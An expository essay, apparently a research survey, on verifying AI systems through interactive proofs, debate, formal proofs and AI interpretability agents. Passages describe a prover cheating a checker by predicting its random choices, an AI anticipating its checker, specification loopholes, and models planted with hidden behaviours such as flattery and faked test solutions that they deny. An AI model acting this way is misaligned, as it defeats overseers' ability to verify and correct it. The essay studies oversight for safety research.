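The simplest evidence is a certificate, which lets a checker confirm an answer with less work than finding it. For example, a list of a hundred compatible students is a certificate that the Dean's housing problem has a solution. *MIP\*=RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) sets out the two usual requirements. Every true claim must have a certificate that the checker accepts (completeness), and no false claim may have one (soundness).

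A single bad input proves that a network is unsafe, but nobody knows of short proofs of safety for all safe ReLU networks. If they existed, every logic puzzle with no solution would also have a short proof that it has none, and most computer scientists doubt that such proofs always exist.

A checker can confirm more if it can ask randomly chosen questions. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a prover (the party that supplies the evidence) shows the checker two diagrams of points joined by lines and claims that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. Nobody knows of a short certificate that works for all such pairs. But the checker can secretly pick one of the diagrams, shuffle its labels, show the prover the result and ask which diagram it came from.

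If the diagrams differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell which one was shuffled. If they don't, the shuffled diagram could equally have come from either, so even a prover with unlimited computing power is right only half the time. A prover that falsely claims they differ therefore has about one chance in a million of answering 20 such questions correctly. This exchange, called an interactive proof, leaves the checker with a tiny chance of error but works however intelligent the prover is.

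### The sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced around 1990, lets a checker confirm the total of a huge number of values without adding them up. For example, let g(x, y) = x + y + xy, where x and y can each be 0 or 1. The four values of g are 0, 1, 1 and 3, which sum to 5. All the arithmetic is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101.

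1. The prover claims that the total is 5 and sends the formula 3X + 1, which is supposed to equal g(X, 0) + g(X, 1). The checker puts in 0 and 1, gets 1 and 4, and sees that they add up to 5.
2. The checker picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 4, and sends it to the prover. The formula gives 13 at 4, so the prover now has to show that g(4, 0) + g(4, 1) = 13.
3. The prover sends 5X + 4, which is supposed to equal g(4, X). The checker puts in 0 and 1, gets 4 and 9, and sees that they add up to 13.
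4. The checker picks another random number, say 7. The formula gives 39. The checker works out g(4, 7) = 4 + 7 + 28 = 39 for itself and accepts the claim.

Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the total is 6. It can't send 3X + 1, because the values at 0 and 1 would add up to 5. It might send 4X + 1, whose values there are 1 and 5. At 4 this formula gives 17, but the true value is 13, so the prover has to lie again in the next round. It might send 9X + 4, whose values at 0 and 1 are 4 and 13, which add up to 17. At 7 that formula gives 67, but the checker calculates 39 and rejects the claim.

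The lie succeeds only if the checker happens to pick a number at which a false formula agrees with the true one. Two different straight lines agree at no more than one of the 101 numbers, so the prover has at most one chance in 101 of escaping detection in each of the two rounds, or at most about 2% altogether. With a prime near 10¹⁸ instead of 101, this limit is about two in 10¹⁸.

With two variables the protocol saves no work, since the checker could just add up the four values. With 60 variables there are about 10¹⁸ values, but the checker needs only 60 short rounds and one calculation of g. If g is a formula that equals 1 for every input on which a system misbehaves and 0 for every other input, a total of zero means that the system never misbehaves. (The prime must then be larger than the number of inputs, so that a large number of failures can't leave a remainder of zero.) The checker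 can thus confirm a safety claim that has no known short certificate.

Lund and colleagues' method soon led to a general theorem, IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers a checker with limited time can confirm by questioning a single prover. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory bounded by some fixed power of the problem's size. Ji and colleagues note that computer scientists believe PSPACE contains problems vastly harder than those with short certificates.

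The protocol spares the checker this work, but the prover still has to do it. In the example with 60 variables, an honest prover may have to add up all 10¹⁸ values. With 300 variables there would be 2 × 10⁹⁰ values, and a superhuman interpreter that couldn't find a more efficient method would be unable to produce a proof.

### Provers who share entanglement

A checker gains even more from questioning two provers who can't talk to each other, much as detectives question suspects in separate rooms. Suppose the provers claim they can divide the points of a diagram into two groups so that at least 90% of the lines run between the groups. The checker picks a line at random and asks each prover which group one end of the line is in. Their answers must agree if it asks both about the same end, and differ if it asks about opposite ends. Ji and colleagues show that provers who often pass this test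 must have a division nearly as good as they claim, though the checker never sees it.

Their theorem, MIP\* = RE, is the basis of Murialdo and colleagues' argument about the robot. It concerns two provers who also share entangled quantum particles, whose measured properties can be correlated in ways that no shared plan could produce. Such provers can convince a checker that a program halts but not, in general, that it runs for ever. This is because a computer can find a nearly winning strategy by trying strategies one after another, so if such strategies could confirm safety, they would be the general certificates of safety that Rice's theorem rules out.

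The result reverses under a different mathematical model of entanglement, called the "commuting operator" model. *MIPco=coRE* (Lin, 2025) proves that a checker could then confirm that a program never halts. But finite quantum systems cannot approximate this model, and nobody knows whether it describes nature. An experiment based on the known examples might need around 10²⁰ possible questions and answers. Even the original theorem depends on ideal equipment. *Nonlocal games with noisy maximally entangled states are decidable* (2021) shows that a common kind of entanglement loses this power when it is noisy. Neither theorem is therefore of much use to an engineer who wants to verify an AI system.

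### Debate between AI systems

Interactive proofs require an exact mathematical claim, whereas people often want to know something vaguer, such as whether a plan is wise. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an AI that writes a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function gives a wrong result. The first AI traces through the function, and the opponent disputes a single step. Eventually they disagree only about which version of a software library the company uses, which the judge can look up without reading the rest of the code.

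Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that if two AIs debate perfectly, a judge with limited time can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. Perfect play requires unlimited computing power, and the judge must be right about the small question that the debate ends on. A real debater may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to say where.

Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false claim with an argument that depends on 1,000 smaller claims all being true. The honest debater knows at least one is false, but finding it might take longer than the age of the universe. If the honest debater challenges one at random, it will probably pick a true one and lose. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that it arose naturally in experiments with human debaters.

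In a 2024 version, doubly efficient debate, the honest debater no longer needs unlimited computing power. But the debaters have to write out a complete argument that a person could judge, though the judge examines only a little of it. In the programming example, the first AI would have to document how and why every piece of its code works. The method doesn't help when the AI knows something it can't explain in full.

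Prover-estimator debate is meant to avoid both drawbacks. The prover, Alice, divides her claim into smaller ones, and the estimator, Bob, gives each a probability. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with that claim until they reach something a person can judge.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw to reject Alice's argument. If one of her 1,000 claims is false and neither of them knows which, Bob can give each claim a 99.9% probability of being true. He then expects one false claim, so he rejects the argument. Alice can't win by objecting to any single probability, because as far as she can tell they are all correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob with computing power comparable to Alice's can win on average when she is dishonest.

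A dishonest Bob can use the same trick on an honest argument. Even if all 1,000 claims are true, his probabilities are each off by only 0.1 percentage points, which is too little for Alice to exploit, and he still rejects the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest Alice only if she has a "stable" argument, in which small changes to the probabilities of the smaller claims have little effect on that of the main claim. A program's tests can provide such an argument if they overlap enough that a few could be wrong without changing the conclusion. A mathematical proof with 1,000 indispensable steps doesn't provide one unless Alice finds another way to divide it up. If she has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

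The result also assumes that a correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that someone could check with the help of human judgements, and that those judgements are right. Bob learns to estimate by playing many times against a fixed version of Alice, so the guarantee doesn't cover an Alice who changes her strategy after he has finished learning. An earlier version of the proof defined stability wrongly, and three of the paper's six authors found and fixed the error.

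### Debate in experiments

Most experiments have used judges who lack information the debaters have. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, AI debaters had read a short story that the judges had not. Human judges answered 88% of questions about the story correctly after a debate and 60% without one, and AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Human judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the mistakes in human consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

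These judges could have understood the stories if they had been allowed to read them. A judge who can't follow the material at all is in a worse position. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues studied gaps in ability, measured on the Elo scale used in chess, by having AI models of different strengths play four oversight games. When the overseen system was 400 points stronger, oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in debate but less than 14% of the time in each of the other three games. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that the success rates in all four games fell as the overseen system grew stronger. In its own experiments, a weaker judge had to reward a stronger model for correct answers during training. It reports that the judge did this better when it also saw a debate.

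*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) reported a less encouraging result. It recorded what judges believed before each debate, so that debate wouldn't get credit for what they already knew. People benefited, but weaker AI judges showed no comparable gains in most settings. Accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40% with GPT-5.2 as the judge, but fell from 85.26% to 78.95% with Claude Sonnet 4.

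Neither change is strong evidence by itself. If debate had no effect, a difference as large as GPT-5.2's would arise by chance about 4% of the time, and one as large as Claude's about 7%. The researchers also tested many settings, so a few such differences are likely by chance. But the theorems about debate assume a judge who is reliable on the final question, and these experiments give little reason to assume that any available AI model will be that reliable.

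### Safety proofs written by AI

A formal proof requires much less judgment from the checker. Each step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a program of a few hundred lines can check that it does. In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that powerful AI systems write programs together with formal proofs that the programs meet a safety standard. Computers would run a program only if it came with a valid proof. People wouldn't have to understand the AI that wrote the program, and the AI couldn't use persuasion to get a bad proof accepted, although it might exploit a bug in the checker.

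Tegmark and Omohundro also want AI to extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to prove things about. Claude and Astra did something like this when they translated the small Breakout network into a program. The 2024 "Guaranteed Safe AI" proposal by David Dalrymple and colleagues is broader, because its guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm.

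AI systems can help write long formal proofs. The original proof of MIP\* = RE is more than 200 pages long. Ji and colleagues report that they used language models to formalise its main statement in Lean, a language whose checker verifies every step. The formal version differs from the written one in minor ways and uses a separate formal proof by OpenAI. Readers don't have to trust the models, but someone must confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the theorem in the paper.

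That comparison is manageable for a theorem but much harder for a safety standard. Suppose an AI proves that its scheduling program never leaves a hospital patient waiting for more than an hour. The program might achieve this by turning patients away. The proof would be valid, and checking it more carefully wouldn't reveal the problem. A more capable AI is more likely to find such loopholes, so relying on its proofs requires people to write the standard more carefully.

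A proof's model of the world causes similar trouble, as with the floor plan that leaves out a door. Dalrymple and colleagues allow the model to be uncertain, so a proof could cover every floor plan consistent with the available measurements. This helps with errors that somebody has anticipated, but it makes the proof harder because the program has to be safe in more possible worlds.

Even with a perfect standard and a perfect model, the proof may be too long. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to solve a problem about colouring whole numbers, and the proof filled 200 terabytes. A computer can check a file of that size, but proofs about large networks might be far longer. A written version of Reluplex's proofs about the aircraft networks would have to cover every case Reluplex considered, even though those networks are tiny. With an interactive proof, the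 checker could avoid reading the whole proof, but the AI would still have to do the computation.

Gumbau Mezquita also points out that an AI required to attach a proof to each action can't take safe actions whose proofs are too complex for the checker. How much this limits the AI depends on its task. A system that controls a valve may still be able to do everything it needs to, but one that negotiates with strangers may be unable to prove that any useful action is safe.

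### Does every supervisor need a supervisor?

Gumbau Mezquita argues that having AI systems supervise each other, as in debate, only moves the problem. A supervisor weaker than the target can inspect only part of its behaviour, so the target can misbehave elsewhere. A supervisor that can represent everything the target might do must be able to run any program. On this argument, that makes it a general AI, which needs its own supervisor. The preprint's theorem is that in a tower of such supervisors, each rewriting its own code, no level can have a certificate of lasting correctness.

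The claim about weak supervisors rests on the preprint's theorem about testing, which doesn't apply to a proof checker. In the sum-check protocol, the checker is far weaker than the prover, but it can verify a claim about 10¹⁸ inputs with near certainty while calculating only one value of g. A cleverer strategy doesn't improve the prover's chance of getting a false claim accepted.

The claim about strong supervisors rests on a confusion between the ability to run any program and general intelligence. Rule 110, a simple cellular automaton, and an ordinary laptop both have that ability without being generally intelligent. The theorem also assumes that the supervisor rewrites itself, which doesn't follow from the ability to run any program. A proof checker, for example, can run the same few hundred lines of code for decades. Even a supervisor that rewrites itself may have its own proof of reliability.

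The argument is more convincing when supervisors give opinions instead of checking evidence. Suppose one AI reads another's plan and declares it safe, and nobody can check the reasons. A third AI that approves of the second adds little, especially if all three learned from similar data and share the same blind spots. To stop the regress, the chain has to end with something people can inspect. A proof checker is small enough to inspect, but people also have to trust the hardware it runs on, the axioms it uses, and the safety standard, which is usually the weakest part.

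A checker therefore doesn't have to be as complex as the target, but there is a limit to how simple it can be. With a single prover, the sum-check protocol requires the checker to calculate g once, which takes roughly as much work as running the target on one input. For a very large network this is a lot of work, but far less than trying every input. The checker also needs the target's exact formula, because it has to evaluate that formula at numbers such as 4 and 7, which the target would never receive as inputs.

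The checker may also learn very little from a successful check. In the example with the two diagrams, the prover gives a one-word answer to each question, and the checker ends up confident that the diagrams differ without knowing how. Cryptographers have designed "zero-knowledge" proofs, from which the checker learns nothing except that the claim is true. Lin cites a proof that every protocol with entangled provers has a zero-knowledge version. So a person could become justifiably certain that a target system is safe without understanding it any better.

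### Can two AI systems predict each other?

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves a limit on reasoners that try to predict each other, regardless of how much they can compute. The theorem is about devices that someone can set up to answer yes-or-no questions. One device "weakly infers" another if, for each question about the other's answer, the first has a setting that guarantees it answers correctly.

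Suppose machines A and B could each infer the other. We set A to answer "Will B say yes?", so A is right only if the two answers match. We set B to answer "Will A say no?", so B is right only if the answers differ. At least one machine must therefore be wrong. The argument requires that every setting of one machine be compatible with every setting of the other, which Wolpert calls distinguishability.

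More computing power doesn't get around the theorem, which holds even for machines that can solve the halting problem. The contradiction comes from the two answers depending on each other, regardless of how hard they are to compute.

The theorem does allow one machine to infer the other. Wolpert imagines a grid in which each square contains a purple arrow and a yellow arrow, each pointing up or down. The purple machine's setting is a row, the yellow machine's setting is a column, and each machine's answer is the arrow of its colour in the square where the row and column meet. If the two arrows match in every square of one row and point in opposite directions in every square of another, the purple machine can use those rows to answer correctly whether the yellow arrow points up or whether it points down, whichever column the yellow machine uses. The yellow machine can't do the same, because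 every column contains a square where the arrows match and one where they don't.

A second theorem concerns "strong inference", in which one device can predict a second device's answer for every setting of the second, and the first device's own setting determines which setting the second uses. This is closer to fully simulating the second device. No two devices can strongly infer each other, even if their settings aren't independent. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) restates this result.

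These theorems matter when a target can anticipate its checker and act on what it expects, like the AI that runs a copy of its checker and does the opposite of whatever the checker concludes. Wolpert's theorem rules out the checker and the target both predicting each other perfectly, but it doesn't guarantee that the checker will be the one that succeeds, and a more capable target may well be the better predictor. The theorems don't limit an interpreter that studies a stored copy of a network, since the copy doesn't predict the interpreter. They also allow two AI systems to predict each other well most of the time.

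In the sum-check protocol, a prover that could predict the checker's choices could cheat. If it knew that the checker's first number would be 4, it could claim a false total of 6 and send 75X + 16. This formula gives 16 at X = 0 and 91 at X = 1, which add up to 6 modulo 101, and at X = 4 it gives 13, the true value. The prover could then answer honestly for the rest of the protocol, and the checker would accept the false total. The checker can prevent this by choosing each number at random after the prover has sent its formula. If the numbers come from an unpredictable physical source, such as radioactive decay, greater intelligence doesn't help the prover guess them.

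## What have AI interpreters of AI systems found, and what limits them?

For most questions about how a language model works, nobody yet knows how to state an answer precisely enough to prove it. Researchers who use AI systems to interpret other AI systems therefore mostly test explanations instead of proving them. Typically, one model generates an explanation of some part of the target system, and the researchers measure how well the explanation predicts what that part does.

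### Scoring an explanation

Suppose a neuron in a language model outputs 8 on the word "seven" and 0 on "cat", "1999" and "the". An AI that has seen the neuron's outputs on other text proposes that it responds to numbers. A second AI, given only this explanation, predicts high outputs on "seven" and "1999" and low outputs on "cat" and "the". The correlation between its predictions and the real outputs is about 0.58, where 1 is a perfect match. The explanation "numbers written as words" would have scored 1.

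In 2023, OpenAI used this method to have GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. Just over 1,000 of them, or about one in 300, got explanations scoring at least 0.8. Explanations written by people also scored poorly, so GPT-4's ability wasn't the only problem. A likely reason, which Ratti describes, is that many neurons jointly represent one feature and each neuron helps represent many features, so a single neuron may have no short explanation.

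A good score also applies only to the kind of text the researchers tested. The two explanations above would score equally well on text without digits. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites OpenAI's study for the warning that a high-scoring label may fail when the data change.

Interventions provide a stricter test. Suppose a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and the proposed explanation is that a certain component copies that name to the end of the sentence. In a technique called activation patching, a researcher can run the model on the same sentence with "Anna" instead of "Mary", record the component's output, and insert it into the original run. If the explanation is right, this should make the model more likely to answer "Anna".

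### Agents that explain circuits

Newer interpreters are often agents, which choose and run their own experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 explain six circuits that human researchers had already explained, including the one that completes the sentence about Mary and John. The agent studied one component at a time and used its experimental tools about 14 times for each. Another AI compared the agent's explanations with the published ones. They often agreed, though not consistently. But Claude did about as well when it received a fixed set of results and explained them in one pass.

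Agreement with experts also proved to be a poor measure. Claude could list the components of the Mary-and-John circuit from memory. To find out how much it relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled data into its experimental results. Its accuracy fell substantially once the mixture was more than 70% scrambled, so memory can't explain everything it got right. Some of the experts' answers were also doubtful. They had labelled one component as attending to the previous word, but in a test on 150 new texts, it attended most to that word only 42% of the time.

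Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a score that doesn't need an expert's answer. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output, so swaps can test whether an interpreter has grouped similar components together. The score runs from −1 to 1. The experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, random groupings between −0.28 and −0.18, and the agent's groupings close to zero on average. The score can detect a bad grouping, but not a wrong description of what a group does.

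Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, instead used networks whose workings were known in advance. They took 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow simple programs, such as counting or sorting, and asked agents to explain the 163 components. Each component had one of five roles. The best agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, named the right role 79% of the time, whereas always guessing the most common role would have been right 44% of the time. An agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked out what the whole circuit did in 83% of cases. The agents did worse at describing single components in detail, where the best average score was 0.59 out of 1.

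The agents usually started with sensible hypotheses but made mistakes when testing them. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, for example, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. In a trial on an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B, Claude correctly explained eight of the ten components in a circuit that adds three numbers. These are good results for a task that people used to do by hand. But the artificial circuits had fewer than two components on average. In both studies, the agents also received the circuit at the start, so they never had to search a whole network for it, which is the task that Adolfi and colleagues proved hard in the worst case.

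### Models that describe activations

Other researchers train a language model to read a target model's activations directly. These are long lists of numbers that the target calculates for each token at each layer. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a model to take in activations and answer ordinary questions about them, such as whether the text they came from was positive. In many of the roughly one million training examples, the copies had to predict the words just before or after those that produced the activations.

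They then tested whether the oracles could recover hidden information from models. In one test, 20 models had each learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, models had learned facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite foods. The oracle saw only activations from a sentence like "My name is Maria Silva" and had to say what Maria liked. Accuracy was about 14% for the openly available models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. An untrained copy of the open models scored about 5%.

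An oracle can work out what text the target was reading and answer from that, which makes oracles hard to evaluate, according to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026). The test with invented people rules this out, because Maria's favourite food appeared nowhere in the text. Still, 14% is low, given that the open models themselves answered such questions correctly more than 80% of the time when asked directly. The answer may not have been in the activations the oracle saw, though.

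Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that oracles often guess wrong and, because they haven't learned to express uncertainty, answer even when they have little evidence. An oracle also doesn't explain the mechanism behind its answer, and its failure to find information doesn't show that the information is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words.

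In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models together. One describes an activation in English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. They scored the models by how closely the rebuilt activation matched the original, which provides a check on the description. Nobody has to supply a correct explanation, so researchers can train on as much text as they like.

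A description can identify an activation without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an early experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet simple classifiers trained directly on the activations were better at sorting them into categories. Chalnev concluded that the high figure mostly confirmed that the cycle of describing activations and rebuilding them from the descriptions worked, not that the descriptions were good.

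Some of the descriptions are also false. In the original study, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so training was expected to remove false claims, but they didn't become less common. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that claims with no support in the source text became more common as reconstruction improved. A modified method limited the increase. Judging claims against the source text may be a little harsh, since the point of reading activations is to find things the text doesn't mention.

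Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging evidence in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They added and subtracted activations to form analogies like "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The descriptions mostly named the expected answer and rarely mentioned the subtracted word. No sentence had produced these combined activations, so the describer can't simply have been recovering the target's text. The describer also worked on lightly retrained versions of the target, with a noticeable loss of accuracy only for the largest of the four models.

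### Finding planted behaviours

An interpreter is more useful if it can find problems nobody told it to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 56 language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit to it. An investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

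The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the target. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another AI write many varied document openings, which the target then continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. Tools that read or changed activations helped less. On the easiest models to investigate, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models with stronger training against confession, they made the investigator slightly worse.

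Individual cases vary more than these averages suggest. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator found this in one of 16 runs by chatting and in 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. Another model gave purely positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. No tool that examined the model's internals helped the investigator find this. But when a different tool made the model write the user's side of conversations, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in up to 15 of 16 runs.

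Good evidence didn't always lead the investigator to a good guess, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One tool let the investigator have the target continue plain text. When the investigator had to write the openings itself, instead of having another AI write them, it never used the tool in two thirds of its runs. In other runs, the tools revealed features connected with programming problems, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and never discovered that the target was faking solutions to pass tests.

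### Repair without interpretation

An AI can also fix a model without explaining what was wrong with it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten problems in small language models, including deception, flattery and obedience to harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying each for about 30 minutes on one chip, and sharing their scores. The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. They also improved results on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

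For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well partly by luck.

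The experiment doesn't test whether agents understand the models they repair. An agent could succeed by trying methods and keeping whatever raised the score, without learning why the original model deceived people. For flattery, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, which requires no knowledge of what caused the flattery. Some methods against harmful requests did build on interpretability research, by editing a direction in the model's activations that earlier researchers had linked to refusal. But the agents took that discovery from the literature, and their scores didn't depend on explaining it.

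### Which failures would a better interpreter avoid?

Some interpreters may have failed because they did too little computation. The *AuditBench* investigator stopped after writing 25,000 tokens, and its best tools worked partly by running far more prompts than it ran on its own. But Haklay and colleagues' agent ran many experiments for each component and gained little over a single pass. Researchers can test whether computation is the limit by letting an interpreter run longer and seeing whether it keeps improving. If its success levels off, something else is limiting it.

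The lack of a correct answer to score against mainly affects the people who test interpreters. A better interpreter won't fix it, and may even score worse if it contradicts a mistaken expert. It helps to test on networks built to follow known programs or networks with planted behaviours, but both may be easier to interpret than ordinary networks. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training like theirs changes a small, readable part of a model. A harder case would be two explanations that predicted the same result for every possible intervention. No experiment could choose between them, though either could be used to predict or control the network.

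English may also be too coarse for what a network represents. Suppose an activation is 4,096 16-bit numbers, or about 8,000 bytes. A 100-word description takes about 600 bytes, so it can't preserve everything unless most of the detail is redundant. According to *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), we can assess how much a description retains by rebuilding the activation from it. Better interpreters could write longer descriptions, invent terms, or use mathematics and code, as Claude and Astra did with the Breakout network. If reconstruction stayed poor until the description was nearly as long as the activation, that would suggest that no summary exists, though a cleverer interpreter might still find one.

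Many of the reported failures occur because interpreters guess, misuse tools or write code that doesn't run. These are ordinary errors, and they vary between models. In Khan and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 was best at planning tests, Claude at running them and Gemini at describing the results, so a system that combined their strengths would probably do better than any one of them. But training for a higher score isn't always enough, as the false claims in activation descriptions show. Showing a lasting limit would require finding that similar errors persist in much stronger interpreters, tested on networks whose workings are known.

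None of these experiments shows a resource limit that applies to every reasoner. All of them used particular interpreters with modest resources, and most of the failures have a simpler explanation. A family of increasingly large networks, each with a known explanation, would provide better evidence. If the computation needed to find the explanation doubled with every few added neurons, for every interpreter tried, it would be reasonable to suspect a resource limit. But a new method could still reduce the computation needed, as Reluplex did for the aircraft networks. Only a proof about that family of networks could rule this out, and for most such families the proof would depend on unproven assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

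### From the interpreter to people

Even a perfect interpreter may be unable to make people understand what it has found, so the target system could remain opaque to them. The interpreter might grasp how a thousand features interact, while a person can think about only a few at a time.

Reading the work of automated researchers is already difficult. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three research projects that AI agents carried out at the organisation Arcadia Impact. Each produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes, full of jargon, and researchers who looked through them often formed wrong or biased impressions. Chen and colleagues made their agents write a short paper about each method before seeing its result, and another AI rejected papers that didn't match the code. This makes each method easier to follow, but with 1,601 methods there is still a lot to read.

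These papers describe training methods that an expert could understand with enough time. A superhuman interpreter might instead use concepts that people lack, though it could sometimes teach those concepts to people. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and showed examples to four grandmasters, who then became better at finding the program's moves in similar positions. Nobody knows how many of a superhuman interpreter's concepts people could learn this way.

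Humphreys distinguishes two scenarios in which this matters to different degrees. In the hybrid scenario, which he takes to be the present one, machines do part of the science and people do the rest, so methods and results have to suit human abilities. In the automated scenario, machines do all of it, and methods and results don't have to fit what people can represent or calculate. Ratti describes the hybrid scenario as one of translation, in which scientists restate what a computer has done in the terms of their own field. Humphreys thought that the representations inside neural networks are often hard to translate in this way.

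An interpreter that reports to people works in the hybrid scenario, even if it does all the interpreting. Chen and colleagues' experiment is closer to the automated scenario. People chose the problems and the tests, but AI systems proposed the methods, reviewed the code and selected what to try next. If a superhuman interpreter passed its findings straight to another AI that retrained the target, no human would need to understand them. But people would still have to decide whether to use the retrained model, which would bring back the problem of translation.

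Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, argues that the opacity of language models makes it much harder to reverse engineer failures in organisations that rely on them. Engineers often learn from disasters by reverse engineering, working back from visible traces to a hidden cause. After a plane crash, for example, they study the flight recorder and may reassemble the wreckage. With a language model, investigators may be able to show that its output contributed to a failure, but not which instructions or internal states caused that output. Schliesser adds that language models have no equivalent of a flight recorder.

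If the developer has kept the weights, the inputs and any random choices, investigators of a language model can repeat a failure exactly and change one thing at a time, which crash investigators can't do with a plane. An AI interpreter could run thousands of such experiments in a day. Investigations therefore lack both a record that organisations could choose to keep and an investigator who can interpret it.

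A commenter on the post argues that a ruler can always send an auditor to find out why a bureaucracy made a decision, but that no auditor could do this for a language model. Schliesser sympathises but doesn't rule out that future developments will make a model's internal steps easier to audit. He also says that opacity is relative to the responsible agent. On that view, even if an interpreter understood a failure, the model could remain opaque to a hospital manager who had to decide whether to keep using it, unless the interpreter could explain the steps to her in time.

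### Trusting an interpreter without understanding it

The manager may not need to follow the steps if she has good reason to trust the interpreter. In 2018, Durán and Formanek defended a similar view about computer simulations, which they call computational reliabilism. They argue that people can be justified in believing a simulation's result without following the calculation if the process behind it is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They name four sources of evidence for reliability: tests of the program against its specification and the real world, checks that different models agree, a record of past successes and failures, and the judgment of experts.

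Researchers can adapt all four to AI interpreters by testing an interpreter on networks that follow known programs, comparing its answers with those of other interpreters, keeping a record of its predictions, and asking experts to examine a sample of its work. People also rely on human experts whose reasoning they can't follow, and Schliesser agrees with another commenter that relying on a language model involves the same kind of opacity.

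One objection is that reliability depends on which cases we count, which philosophers call the generality problem. Averaged across its tools, the *AuditBench* investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on one group of models and 22.2% on another. The groups differed only in how the researchers had trained them, yet someone who knew only the first figure would trust the investigator too much on a model from the second group. A superhuman interpreter's record would come mostly from networks that people could check independently, but people would most need the interpreter for networks they couldn't check.

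Even a perfect test record can leave a lot of uncertainty, because random tests can miss rare failures. An interpreter that is right about 300 test networks in a row could still be wrong about 1% of similar ones, and test networks with known answers are hard to obtain.

Agreement between interpreters may also be weaker evidence than it looks. Three interpreters that are each wrong 10% of the time will all be wrong together in one case in 1,000 if their errors are independent, but this could rise to one in ten if they share the same blind spots. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI systems with shared weights, data and training may make more correlated errors than people do. It adds that their mistakes may not resemble human ones, and that training tends to leave the mistakes human reviewers are least likely to notice. If so, expert judgment would be weaker evidence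 too.

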